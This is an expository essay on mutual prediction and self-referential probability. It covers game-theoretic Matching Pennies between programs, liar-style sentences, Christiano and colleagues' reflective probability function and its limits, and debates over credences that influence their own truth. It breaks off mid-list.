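# Mutual prediction among agents whose behaviour depends on each other's probabilities

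## The problem of predicting an agent that is predicting you

In mutual prediction, two or more agents each forecast what the others will do and act on their forecasts, which changes what the others have to forecast. Firms that set prices against each other do this, and so do chess players. A weather forecaster does not, because the forecast has no effect on the rain. Economists study mutual prediction in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Logicians study a close relative of it in the paradoxes of self-reference, and artificial intelligence researchers encounter it whenever one program has to reason about another that is equally capable. Programs are also the cleanest test case, because one program can have the complete source code of another, which rules out missing information as the cause of a wrong forecast.

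### Two programs play Matching Pennies

In Matching Pennies, two players, Matcher and Evader, each choose heads or tails. Matcher wins if the choices agree, and Evader wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and that each has the other's source code. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, shows how to write such a pair. Because the programs are deterministic, each definitely plays heads or definitely plays tails, and it seems that a good enough predictor could work out which.

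Matcher and Evader cannot both predict each other correctly. Suppose they do, and Matcher plays heads. Evader predicts this and plays tails. Matcher predicts that and plays tails, which contradicts the supposition that it plays heads. If Matcher plays tails instead, Evader plays heads, so Matcher plays heads, which is again a contradiction. Starting from Evader's move gives the same result, because one program loses in each of the four possible outcomes, and it would have switched if it had predicted the other's move.

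The most obvious way for Matcher to predict Evader is to run Evader's code and look at the output. If Evader is a simple program that always plays tails, this works and Matcher wins. But if Evader also begins by running Matcher's code, then Matcher's simulation of Evader contains a simulation of Matcher, which contains another simulation of Evader, and so on without end, so neither program ever reaches the line where it makes its choice. The economist Ken Binmore recognized this problem early. His *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) imagined a game that opens with the players exchanging Gödel numbers, single numbers that each encode a machine's entire design. In a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, he grants that a universal Turing machine (a program that can run any other program from its description) can predict its opponent, but he argues that no machine can make such forecasts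 without error while it is also one of the players.

Giving both players something stronger than a computer does not break the loop. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that reports whether any given ordinary program ever stops. A player with a halting oracle can predict any opponent that is an ordinary program. But if Evader also has a halting oracle, Evader is no longer an ordinary program, and the oracle does not work on machines that consult halting oracles. A stronger oracle could cover those machines, but not players who have the stronger oracle.

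*Topological truth predicates* (Fallenstein, 2014) explains that one oracle cannot cover the very machines that consult it, because someone could build a machine that looks up its own output and then produces the opposite. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) considers letting the oracle give any answer about programs that never stop, but this does not help because the contrary machine does stop. A stronger machine can therefore predict a weaker one, but two equally strong machines cannot both predict each other in this way, and theirs is the more interesting case.

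### How a sentence can refer to itself

The contrary machine is a version of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). In the 1930s, logicians worked out how little is needed to produce the paradox in a formal language. The language of arithmetic has no word for "this", but it can refer to sentences if each one is given a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes a method that pairs each symbol with a number and then encodes each string of symbols as a single number, so that a machine can convert in either direction. A claim about sentences, such as that a certain sentence is an axiom, then becomes a claim about numbers, which the language can express.

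Self-reference comes from the diagonal lemma. For any property A of numbers that the language can express, the lemma provides a sentence D such that the theory proves that D holds if and only if the code of D has property A. The theory needs only a modest amount of arithmetic for this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the full proof, which uses one mechanical operation, writing a number in a formula's gap. Let B be the formula "the sentence that results from writing the number x in the gap of formula number x has property A", where x marks the gap. B is a formula, so it has a code number, say k. Writing k in B's gap gives a sentence D, which is the claim that the sentence that results from writing k in the gap of formula number k has property A. But formula number k is B, and writing k in its gap gives D, so D is the claim that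 D itself has property A.

People often gloss this by saying that D "says of itself" that it has property A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this gloss overstates the lemma, which guarantees only that the two sentences have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. The paradoxes require only the same truth value.

Now let the property be "is the code of a sentence that is not true", and suppose that the language can express it. The lemma gives a sentence L that holds exactly when L is not true. Any adequate definition of truth must also imply that each sentence is true exactly when it holds, so L is true exactly when it is not true. Hence no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can define truth for its own language. This is Alfred Tarski's theorem, although Kurt Gödel noticed it first, while working towards his incompleteness theorems. Tarski responded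 by separating the language under discussion from a richer language used to discuss it. The ladder of oracles has the same structure, since each level describes only the levels below it.

### The probabilistic liar

Real forecasters usually give probabilities rather than claim to know what another agent will do. Replacing "true" and "false" with probabilities does not resolve the paradox, at least not straight away.

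A probability function P assigns every sentence of a formal language a number between 0 and 1. P is coherent if it agrees with some probability measure over the models of the language, which are the possible ways for all its sentences to come out true or false together. Logically equivalent sentences then get equal values. If the language also has a symbol for P, it can express claims about an agent's own probabilities, and the diagonal lemma yields a sentence G that is true exactly when P(G) is less than 1/2. G is a probabilistic liar, meaning a sentence that is true exactly when the agent gives it a probability below a stated threshold. G is the central example in Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015).

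What probability should the agent give to G? Assume the agent is coherent, is certain of what its theory proves, and knows its own probabilities exactly.

- If P(G) is 0.3, the agent is certain that P(G) is below 1/2. That claim is provably equivalent to G, so the agent is certain of G, and P(G) is 1.
- If P(G) is 0.8, the agent is certain that P(G) is not below 1/2. So it is certain that G is false, and P(G) is 0.
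- If P(G) is exactly 1/2, it is again not below 1/2, and P(G) is 0.

Every other value fails in one of these ways. These failures depend heavily on the assumption that the agent knows its own probabilities exactly. An agent with P(G) = 0.3 and only a rough idea of its own probabilities has just given a low probability to a true sentence, which is common.

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, locate the clash more precisely, in the combination of probability with perfect introspection. Their system has the usual rules for adding probabilities and a rule that anything provable gets probability 1. They then add the axiom that an agent who is certain of something is certain that it is certain. Take the liar with threshold 1, a sentence that is true exactly when its probability is less than 1. If its probability were 1, the agent would be certain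 of that, hence certain that the sentence is false, and the probability would be 0. So the probability is less than 1. But that makes the sentence true, so the system has proved it, and the rule about provable sentences gives it probability 1, which is a contradiction. Without the added axiom the system is consistent, and it remains so if one adds the converse principle, that an agent who is certain that it is certain of something really is certain of it.

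Campbell-Moore argues against avoiding the problem by banning sentences like G. Languages that exclude self-reference also have trouble with harmless generalisations, such as "Annie is certain that Billy is unsure about something". Self-reference can also arise by accident. In her example, a candidate named Smith says he has little confidence in anything the next Prime Minister says today, not knowing that he is about to win. Whether the ban covered his sentence would depend on the election result.

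The other way out is to relax the demand for exact self-knowledge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced that a language can contain its own probability function P, even though it cannot contain its own truth predicate, if the reflection principle is stated carefully enough. This principle requires what P implies about its own values to match those values.

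The probabilistic liar is also a move in Matching Pennies. Let G be "Evader plays heads", and suppose Evader can read Matcher's probability for G. If that probability is below 1/2, Matcher will play tails, so Evader plays heads and G is true. If it is above 1/2, Matcher will play heads, so Evader plays tails and G is false. An important difference is that at exactly 1/2 the liar sentence has a definite truth value, whereas Matcher has no reason to prefer heads or tails.

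### Games, equilibria and fixed points

Game theory's answer relies on that tie, as three two-player games illustrate. Each table cell gives the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

| Game (first action, second action) | Both play the first | Row first, column second | Row second, column first | Both play the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies (heads, tails) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
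| Prisoner's Dilemma (cooperate, defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Coordination (A, B) | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player using a mixed strategy chooses an action at random with stated probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, if Evader plays heads with probability q, Matcher's expected payoff is q from playing heads and 1 − q from playing tails. These are equal only when q = 1/2. The same calculation holds for Evader, so the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players toss fair coins and each has an expected payoff of 1/2. The best prediction either player can then make of the other is the correct probabilities, and neither can gain from knowing them.

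The other two games have equilibria in which neither player randomises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so the only equilibrium is mutual defection at 1 each, although mutual cooperation would give both players 3. The coordination game has three equilibria: both play A, both play B, or each plays A with probability 1/3. The last is the worst, with an expected payoff of 2/3 each.

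Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. The usual proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to rules that assign to each point in a space a set of permitted responses in the same space. A fixed point is a point that is a permitted response to itself. For a game, the points are combinations of mixed strategies and the permitted responses are the best replies, so a fixed point is a Nash equilibrium. The theorem guarantees a fixed point when the space is convex (it contains every mixture of any two of its points), closed and bounded, and the rule meets two conditions. First, each set of permitted responses must be nonempty and convex. Second, the rule must have a closed graph, which means that if a sequence of points converges and permitted responses to them also converge, the limit of the responses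 is a permitted response to the limit of the points.

The liar with threshold 1/2 shows why the theorem requires a closed graph and convex sets of responses. Let x be the agent's probability for G, and let the response be the probability that the argument above requires the agent to assign: 1 if x is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. No x is the response to itself. The graph is not closed, because the response stays at 1 as x rises towards 1/2 and then drops to 0 at 1/2 itself. Allowing both 0 and 1 as responses at that point closes the graph, but the set of those two numbers is not convex. Allowing every number between them as well makes the set convex, and x = 1/2 becomes a permitted response to itself. In Matching Pennies these intermediate responses need no separate stipulation, because a player who is indifferent between two actions may mix them in any proportion. Languages with infinitely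 many sentences require an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem, which Fallenstein uses.

Equilibrium also requires some account of what makes one action better than another, and there are two main accounts for agents that predict each other. In causal decision theory, an agent compares the expected payoffs of its actions while holding fixed everything its choice does not cause, including the other player's move. A causal agent defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, because defection adds 1 or 2 points to its payoff whatever the copy does. In evidential decision theory, an agent compares the payoffs it would expect on learning that it had taken each action. An evidential agent cooperates with its copy, because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy cooperates too, and mutual cooperation gives it 3 points while mutual defection gives it 1.

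Causal decision theory can also take limited account of such evidence. Fallenstein and colleagues discuss self-ratification, a condition from James Joyce and Allan Gibbard. An action meets the condition if it still has the best effects after the agent has updated on taking it. If Evader is an accurate predictor in Matching Pennies, Matcher can meet the condition by tossing a coin but not by playing heads, because playing heads is evidence that Evader has foreseen it and is playing tails.

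Any proposed way of handling mutual prediction raises three questions. The first is whether consistent beliefs exist, which they do for players with coins but not for the two deterministic programs.

Agents may not be able to compute those beliefs or learn them from experience. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that the point exists but gives no procedure for finding it, and the obstacles can be severe even in familiar games. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996) shows that in a large class of repeated games where later rounds count for less, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can carry out some strategies to which no program can carry out a best response.

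The remaining question is which set of consistent beliefs the agents reach when there are several. Game theorists have tried to rule some out with stricter definitions of equilibrium, and in 1987 Binmore could already name at least ten serious rival definitions for games played in stages. In the coordination game, a player who expects A and plays A has consistent beliefs, as does one who expects B and plays B. If the two meet, both get 0.

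## A probability function that can describe itself

The result that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in 2013 comes from *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a draft by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) explains that they were studying AI systems that design their own successors, not games. A mathematical theory can generally prove only weaker theories sound, so a system that requires such a proof before trusting a successor seems to lose mathematical strength with every generation. The four hoped that a system could instead assign sensible probabilities to claims about its own reasoning. During a week-long workshop, they showed that one version of this idea after another failed. The day after the workshop was due to end, they found a version that seemed to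 work.

They were also dissatisfied with a standard treatment of the liar paradox, which leaves the liar sentence neither true nor false. In the excerpt that MIRI published, they object that a language with this treatment cannot express that a sentence is undefined, and that there is no limit on how many sentences are undefined. Many ordinary claims about sentences become undefined along with the paradoxical ones. Assigning a sentence a probability between 0 and 1 retains more information than labelling it "undefined".

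### What coherence requires

Start with a language L and a base theory T, such as Peano arithmetic or the set theory ZFC. Coherence, as before, means that some weighting of the models of L, with total weight 1, makes P(φ) the total weight of the models in which φ is true. The *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* replaces this definition with three conditions on P itself:

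1. P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for all sentences φ and ψ.
2. P(φ) = 1 if φ is a tautology.
3. P(φ) = 0 if φ is a contradiction.

These conditions are equivalent to coherence, provided that P takes values between 0 and 1 and treats logically equivalent sentences alike. Any weighting of models satisfies them. To get from the conditions back to a weighting, we build a theory at random, going through all the sentences in a fixed order. Whenever the choices so far leave a sentence φ open, we add either φ, with the probability that P gives it conditional on those choices, or its negation. The result is a complete and consistent theory that contains φ with probability P(φ). Every consistent theory has a model, so this random process also gives a weighting of models.

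A coherent probability function cannot give 1/2 to every sentence that a theory such as ZF set theory neither proves nor refutes. A reader of Yudkowsky's post asked why one could not do this, giving probability 1 to whatever is provable and 0 to whatever is refutable. Another reader answered with three claims that ZF leaves undecided: that the axiom of choice is false, that it is true and the continuum hypothesis is false, and that both are true. Exactly one of the three must hold, so their probabilities have to add up to 1, but giving each 1/2 makes the total 1.5.

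The draft requires one more thing of P, that it give probability 1 to every theorem of T.

### The strong reflection principle is contradictory

Adding a symbol for P to the language gives an extended language, L′. P is this symbol when it appears inside quotation marks, in a sentence of L′, and the agent's actual probability function when it appears outside them. For example, P("P(φ) < 0.4") is the probability the agent gives to the claim that its probability for φ is below 0.4.

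Coherence alone does not connect the two. A coherent function can have P(φ) = 1 and also P("P(φ) = 1") = 0, in which case the agent is certain of φ and certain that it is not. A reflection principle is supposed to exclude this. The strong version requires, for every sentence φ of L′ and all rational numbers a and b:

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The agent would then be certain of every true claim of this form and of no false one. Let G be the liar with threshold 1, which is true exactly when P(G) is below 1. If P(G) is below 1, the agent is certain of that and therefore of G, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, the agent is certain of "P(G) < 1", and the principle then implies that P(G) is below 1. Both cases are contradictory, so no coherent function satisfies the strong principle, for much the same reason that Tarski's theorem rules out a truth predicate.

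### Open intervals

Christiano and his co-authors kept one direction:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The interval is open, so it excludes its endpoints. If P(φ) is 0.4, the agent is certain that the value lies between 0.39 and 0.41, between 0.3999 and 0.4001, and within any smaller margin around 0.4. But the principle does not make the agent certain that the value is exactly 0.4, because no open interval contains only that number.

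A converse follows from coherence:

If P("a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b") > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

To derive it, suppose that P(φ) is below a. Then P(φ) lies strictly between −1 and a, and the agent is certain that it does. Because the agent is coherent, it gives probability 0 to "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b", which contradicts what it is certain of. The same argument works if P(φ) is above b. So if the agent gives any positive probability to a claim that one of its probabilities lies in a closed interval, the claim is true.

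G, the sentence "P(G) < 1" from the previous argument, no longer leads to a contradiction. If P(G) were below 1, the agent would be certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. So P(G) must be 1, and the agent is certain of the false claim that P(G) < 1. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a reader raised this case as a possible flaw. Christiano replied that P can be wrong about its own values by an infinitesimal amount, smaller than every positive rational number, and that one should expect this error to show up in exact claims.

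### A liar with threshold 0.7

Let G be true exactly when P(G) is below 0.7. As with the threshold of 1/2, a lower value of P(G) would make the agent certain of G, and a higher value would make it certain that G is false. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) must be 0.7. This value causes no contradiction because the agent is not certain which side of 0.7 its probability lies on.

Since G is equivalent to "P(G) < 0.7", the agent must give that claim probability 0.7 too. The rest follows from coherence and the reflection principle.

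| Claim | Is it true? | Probability the agent gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 < P(G) < 0.71 | yes | 1 |
| 0.699999 < P(G) < 0.700001 | yes | 1 |
| P(G) < 0.69 | no | 0 |
| P(G) < 0.7 (equivalent to G) | no | 0.7 |
| P(G) ≥ 0.7 | yes | 0.3 |
| P(G) = 0.7 | yes | at most 0.3 |

So the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that its probability for G is very slightly below 0.7, and a 30% chance that it is 0.7 or barely above. For any threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, P(G) must be p, but the agent cannot be certain that it is.

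The "tiny bit" is an infinitesimal. If a model is drawn according to the agent's weighting, then with probability 1 the model's value for P(G) is within 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on of 0.7. The only real number that meets all these conditions is 0.7 itself. But in 70% of the models by weight, the value is below 0.7, so these models must contain infinitesimals. Logicians call such models nonstandard and use them routinely, but it is odd for an agent's beliefs about itself to depend on them.

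By contrast, the truth-teller in Maurmann's *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) is a sentence that supports itself, because it is true exactly when its probability is above a threshold. If the probability is above the threshold, the agent is certain that it is, so the probability must be 1. If it is below, the probability must be 0. The probability can also equal the threshold, and Maurmann found no way to narrow the possibilities further.

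In the coordination game, let G be "the column player plays A", where P gives the row player's probabilities and the column player can read them. The row player does better with A when P(G) is above 1/3, and the column player wants to match, so G is true exactly when P(G) is above 1/3. The reflection principle permits three values of P(G), 0, 1/3 and 1, which are the probabilities of A in the game's three equilibria. Like Nash equilibrium, it leaves open which of the three holds.

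### Why such a function exists

The 0.7 example shows what P must look like if it exists. The draft uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that such a P does exist for all the sentences of L′ at once.

The points of the space are the coherent functions on L′ that give probability 1 to every theorem of T. Each function is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each sentence, so the space has infinitely many dimensions. The space is not empty, because T has a model and putting all the weight on that model gives such a function. It is convex, because a mixture of two weightings of models is another weighting. In infinitely many dimensions, the theorem requires the space to be compact, which here means that every sequence of functions has a subsequence that converges to a function in the space. The space is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, a standard result in topology.

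A function Q in the space is a permitted response to a function P if Q gives probability 1 to every true claim of the form "a < P(φ) < b" with rational a and b. This means that Q describes P correctly to within any margin. A fixed point is a permitted response to itself, so it describes itself correctly to within any margin, as the weak reflection principle requires.

Three properties of the rule remain to check:

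- Some response always exists. Take a model of T, interpret the new symbol as P itself, and put all the weight on that model.
- The set of responses is convex. If two functions both give a claim probability 1, so does any mixture of them.
- The graph is closed. Suppose that functions P₁, P₂, … converge to P, that each Qₙ is a permitted response to Pₙ, and that the Qₙ converge to Q. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(φ) once n is large enough. From then on Qₙ gives "a < P(φ) < b" probability 1, so Q does too.

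The last step needs open intervals. If P(φ) were exactly b and the interval included b, the values Pₙ(φ) could approach b from above without ever entering the interval. The liar sentence G already rules out closed intervals, because an agent with P(G) = 0.7 would have to be certain of "P(G) ≥ 0.7" and hence that G is false.

The rule also allows the intermediate responses that were missing in the liar case in the earlier argument about closed graphs and convex sets. When P(G) is 0.7, the true claims about open intervals do not settle whether P(G) is slightly below 0.7, so a permitted response may give G any probability from 0 to 1, including 0.7.

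The first of the three properties requires that no axiom of T mention the new symbol, so that a model of T stays a model after adding it. In the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a reader pointed out that this restriction prevents ZFC from forming sets by conditions that involve P. Christiano agreed and explained that some such axioms would restrict P. For example, if an axiom provides a set S such that "x is in S" always has the same probability as "x is not in x", then substituting S for x shows that "S is in S" and its negation are equally probable, so both have probability 1/2.

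### Existence without an algorithm

The proof gives no method for calculating P. As Christiano noted in the same discussion, no program can give every theorem of Peano arithmetic a probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2. A coherent probability function that gives every theorem probability 1 would do that, so it can't be computed, even without the reflection principle.

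Another reader objected that the authors had not shown P to be definable in the language it describes. They had added a new symbol for P, which might amount to using a richer language. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, based on work with Sam Eisenstat, answers this objection by constructing a P that satisfies the reflection principle for its own defining formula. The difficulty is that T might prove something false or awkward about the formula, and then no coherent P that respects T could describe itself correctly.

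To avoid this, the construction first searches for a proof in T that the function will not behave in some particular way on some finite set of sentences. If it finds one, it makes the function behave in exactly the way the proof rules out. A consistent T therefore has no such proof, so the search fails and the construction goes on to produce a fixed point.

The resulting function is limit-computable, which means that a program's successive guesses converge to the right values, but nothing indicates when they are close. One drawback is that T can prove almost nothing specific about the function. Christiano did not see this as a serious problem, since an agent could still learn about its own probabilities by observing them.

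The agent's probability function can be defined here partly because the agent gives weight to nonstandard models. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) studies probability functions that allow only the standard interpretation of arithmetic. Such a function gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. No formula of arithmetic can define it, because that formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

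A practical reasoner has to give up more. MIRI's *New report* (2014) describes Christiano's next attempt, a proposed tractable algorithm that relaxes logical consistency.

### What the agent cannot affirm about itself

The converse principle is a form of self-trust: if the agent gives any positive probability to the claim that its probability for φ is at least 0.9, then its probability for φ is at least 0.9. A consistent theory cannot have an equivalent principle for ordinary provability, because by Löb's theorem it proves "if θ is provable, then θ" only when it already proves θ. A similar argument might seem to force the agent to be certain of everything.

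Maurmann shows where the argument fails. For any sentence θ, let L be equivalent to "if P(L) > 0, then P(θ) = 1". Suppose P(L) > 0. The agent is then certain that P(L) > 0, so it gives positive probability to "P(θ) = 1", and by the converse principle P(θ) really is 1. So if P(L) > 0, then P(θ) = 1, which is the condition that L expresses. In Löb's proof, the theory would now prove L. But here the condition is equivalent to "P(L) = 0 or P(θ) = 1", which involves exact values, and the reflection principle makes the agent certain only of strict inequalities. The agent can therefore give L probability 0 even though the condition holds, and must do so whenever P(θ) < 1.

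The agent also trusts itself only one claim at a time. It gives probability 1 to each true claim about an open interval, but it cannot affirm the general rule that the reflection principle holds for all φ, a and b. Christiano pointed out in the discussion that this rule is true and that P gives it probability 0.

The sentence G, which is true exactly when P(G) < 1, shows why the agent cannot be certain of the rule. Reasoning from outside the agent, we used the weak principle to prove that P(G) is 1. An agent certain of the general rule and of its own coherence could repeat this proof and become certain that P(G) is 1. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0 instead of 1.

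A later paper, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle*, extends this result to any positive probability. Let R be the conjunction of coherence and the inner reflection principle. Suppose P(R) is positive, and let G be equivalent to "P(G and R) < P(R)". If R is true and P(G and R) is less than P(R), then some rational number lies between the two probabilities. By R, the agent is certain that P(G and R) is below this number and that P(R) is above it. It is therefore certain of G, so P(G and R) equals P(R), a contradiction. So R implies that G is false, and P(G and R) is 0, which is less than P(R). By the weak principle, the agent is certain of this inequality and therefore of G. Then P(G and R) equals P(R), which is impossible because P(G and R) is 0 and P(R) is positive.

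This undermines a plan the post describes. Its author had hoped, with Christiano and Fallenstein, to start with a function that gave its own reflection principle positive probability and gain self-trust by repeatedly conditioning on the principle. The plan could still work only with a weaker principle.

The limit also matters for predicting others. An agent would like to apply the general rule to an opponent with the same kind of beliefs. But a coherent P that satisfies the weak principle assigns that rule probability 0 when the opponent's probability function is P itself.

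The self-trust that Christiano's logic does permit can be misplaced. In the procrastination paradox, each agent in an endless line can press a button or leave it to the next, and all of them want someone to press it eventually. Each may leave it because it is sure that a later agent will press it, and then nobody does. According to *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, agents that reason with Christiano's logic fail in this way.

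### Is the weak principle an old idea?

One reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* doubted that an implication in only one direction was much of an advance. Tarski's requirement for truth also has two halves: if A, then "A" is true, and if "A" is true, then A. Logicians have long had consistent theories that keep only one half. Theories that keep only the first have gluts, cases in which a sentence and its negation both count as true, and theories that keep only the second have gaps, in which neither does. The weak principle resembles the first half, and the reader asked what would stop P from satisfying it trivially by giving probability 1 to every claim about its own values.

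Christiano replied that coherence prevents this, because an agent cannot be certain both that P(φ) is above 0.4 and that it is below 0.4. He also pointed to the converse principle, which holds for closed intervals. The reader then reduced the objection to a much smaller one, that the agent accepts slightly more strict inequalities than are true. Christiano agreed, added that it accepts slightly too few non-strict ones, and suggested that these errors fit together in a way that gluts or gaps alone do not. He would have preferred exact statements, but he compared doing without them to the way programmers avoid relying on exact equality between rounded decimal numbers.

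It is a good reply to the charge of triviality. Another participant had a more lasting worry, that a stronger result might be possible. This participant would find an infinitesimal error satisfying if someone had proved that nothing better was possible. The liar sentence proves part of this, since no coherent function can be exactly right about its own values at every threshold, but it does not show that the weak principle is the strongest one available.

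### Acting on an exact threshold

Christiano's analogy with rounding works for an agent that only describes its probabilities, but an agent that acts on them may have to settle the exact comparison that P leaves open.

In the Matching Pennies version of the liar, Evader reads Matcher's probability for G, the sentence "Evader plays heads", and plays heads only if it is below 1/2. By the argument above, P(G) is exactly 1/2, so Evader plays tails. Over a thousand rounds, Evader would play tails every time, while Matcher's probability for heads stayed at 1/2. Matcher's beliefs are coherent and satisfy the reflection principle, but they do not match how often Evader plays heads. Matcher's error about P(G) is only infinitesimal, but it determines Evader's move.

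Thresholds of this kind are common. Any agent that picks the action with the higher expected payoff switches actions at the point where the expected payoffs are equal, and in the equilibrium of Matching Pennies both players are exactly at that point.

The principle can also permit bad decisions when the options are not tied. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined a sentence G that is true exactly when P(G) is below 0.1, and an agent choosing between action A, which yields 10 if G is false and 0 if it is true, and action B, which yields 5. P(G) must be 0.1, so G is false and A would yield 10. Yet the commenter argued that a coherent, reflective agent can be certain that it will choose B. The probability of A is then 0, and in the nonstandard models it may be infinitesimal. The probability of G given A becomes a ratio of two infinitesimals, which the reflection principle does not constrain.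 If that ratio is 0.6, the agent values A at only 4 and chooses B, as it expected.

A reflective P is therefore not enough when an agent's probability exactly equals its threshold. Something must also determine what the agent does, and the other agents' forecasts must match how often it takes each action. The nonstandard models allow a forecast of 1/2 for Evader, but they do not give Evader a way to randomize.

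## Forecasts that make themselves false

In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) adapts an example from Greaves to describe a human counterpart to Evader, an insecure boss. Alice is up for promotion, and her boss promotes only people who seem to lack confidence. Alice is bad at acting, so she will get the promotion exactly when her credence (degree of belief) that she will get it is below 1/2. If Alice knows how her boss decides, "Alice will get the promotion" behaves just like G, the probabilistic liar with threshold 1/2.

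Egan and Elga argued in 2005 that Alice should not believe the description of her own situation. They held that a rational person never learns that her considered opinions are the opposite of the truth, because she could not believe this while being coherent and knowing what she believes. Campbell-Moore objects that this does not help with G. Arithmetic proves that G is equivalent to "P(G) < 1/2", so anyone who refuses to believe the equivalence refuses to believe a theorem.

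### Scoring Alice's credences

A standard argument that rational credences must be coherent starts from accuracy. Credences are accurate when they are close to 1 for truths and close to 0 for falsehoods. The Brier score measures inaccuracy as the average squared distance from those values. On this argument, a set of credences is irrational if some alternative has a lower score however the world turns out. This rules out exactly the incoherent sets.

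Suppose Alice has credence 1/2 that she will get the promotion and credence 1 that she will not. Credences of 1/4 and 3/4 would have a lower mean squared error whether she gets it (0.5625 against 0.625) or not (0.0625 against 0.125). By the usual argument, her credences are therefore irrational.

In "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013), Michael Caie argued that this comparison is a mistake when credences affect the facts. If Alice had credences of 1/4 and 3/4, she would get the promotion, so she could never score 0.0625 with those credences. Caie proposed scoring each set of credences only in the world that would be actual if the agent had them, much as we judge an act by what would follow from it.

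| Credence in promotion | Credence in no promotion | Coherent? | Does she get it? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | yes | yes | 0.49 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | yes | yes | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | no | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | yes | no | 0.64 |
| 0.49 | 0 | no | yes | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1 | no | no | 0.125 |

Alice's best coherent credences are 1/2 in the promotion and 1/2 in its negation, which score 0.25 (lower is better). The best pair overall is 1/2 and 1, which scores 0.125. Alice gets the promotion if her credence in it is below 1/2 and misses it otherwise, so that credence is always wrong by at least 1/2. Her credence in the negation has no effect on the boss, so it can be exactly right. If she is coherent, the two credences add up to 1, so both are wrong by the same amount. On Caie's criterion, she should therefore be certain that she will not get the promotion and also have credence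 1/2 that she will.

### Objections to Caie's criterion

The PhilPeople abstract of Campbell-Moore's 2015 reply to Caie lists three problems with his criterion: it conflicts with considerations about betting, the credences it recommends depend on how one measures inaccuracy, and it leads rational agents to fail at introspection. Her thesis adds that the criterion can require different credences in logically equivalent sentences, and credences below 0.

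Minimising squared error can require an agent to give equivalent sentences different credences, or to have a negative credence. For the first case, let G be provably equivalent to "P(G) < 1/2", and score the agent on G, its negation and "P(G) < 1/2" together. The best credences are 1/2, 1 and 0 respectively. Only the credence in G affects which sentences are true, so the other two credences can match the truth exactly. For the second case, take a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is below 1/2 and is not −0.1. At −0.1 the sentence is false and the squared error is 0.01, whereas any credence from 0 to 1 has a squared error of at least 0.25.

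Someone who has already given up coherence might accept these results too. But the results suggest that the criterion tests something other than what to believe. A credence of −0.1 does well because holding it brings about convenient facts. That may be a reason to want the credence, but it is hardly evidence about whether the sentence is true.

Campbell-Moore suggests that the agent should instead use her present credences to judge how accurate the candidate credences would be. Alice never reaches a stable credence this way. If her credence is 0.3 and she knows it, she can tell that she will get the promotion, so 1 looks best. Once her credence is 1, she can tell that she will not get it, so 0 looks best, and once it is 0, 1 looks best again.

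Alice also does badly if she bets on G at the odds her credence suggests. If her credence x is at least 1/2, G is false, so an opponent can sell her a bet on G for x and she loses x. If x is below 1/2, G is true, so the opponent can buy the bet from her for x and collect 1, and she loses 1 − x. Either way she loses at least 1/2, whether or not her other credences fit with x. Campbell-Moore concludes that an agent in this case should not bet at the odds her credences suggest. That seems right, since the offer of the bet depends on her credence.

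### Leaving some probabilities undetermined

Campbell-Moore's own account of such sentences adapts Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, which evaluates sentences in stages. To evaluate "'0 = 0' is true", one first evaluates "0 = 0". The liar sentence never gets a value, because evaluating it would require already having its value.

For probabilities, the construction needs a set of possible worlds, each with a probability measure over all the worlds that represents what the agent believes there. Campbell-Moore uses an urn with 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. There is one world for each colour, and in both the blue world and the red world the agent gives those two worlds probability 1/2 each. The evaluation then runs as follows:

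- At stage 0, no sentence has a value.
- At stage 1, sentences that mention neither truth nor probability get their values. "The ball is blue" is true in the blue world and false in the others.
- At stage 2, "P(the ball is blue) = 1/2" becomes true in the blue and red worlds.
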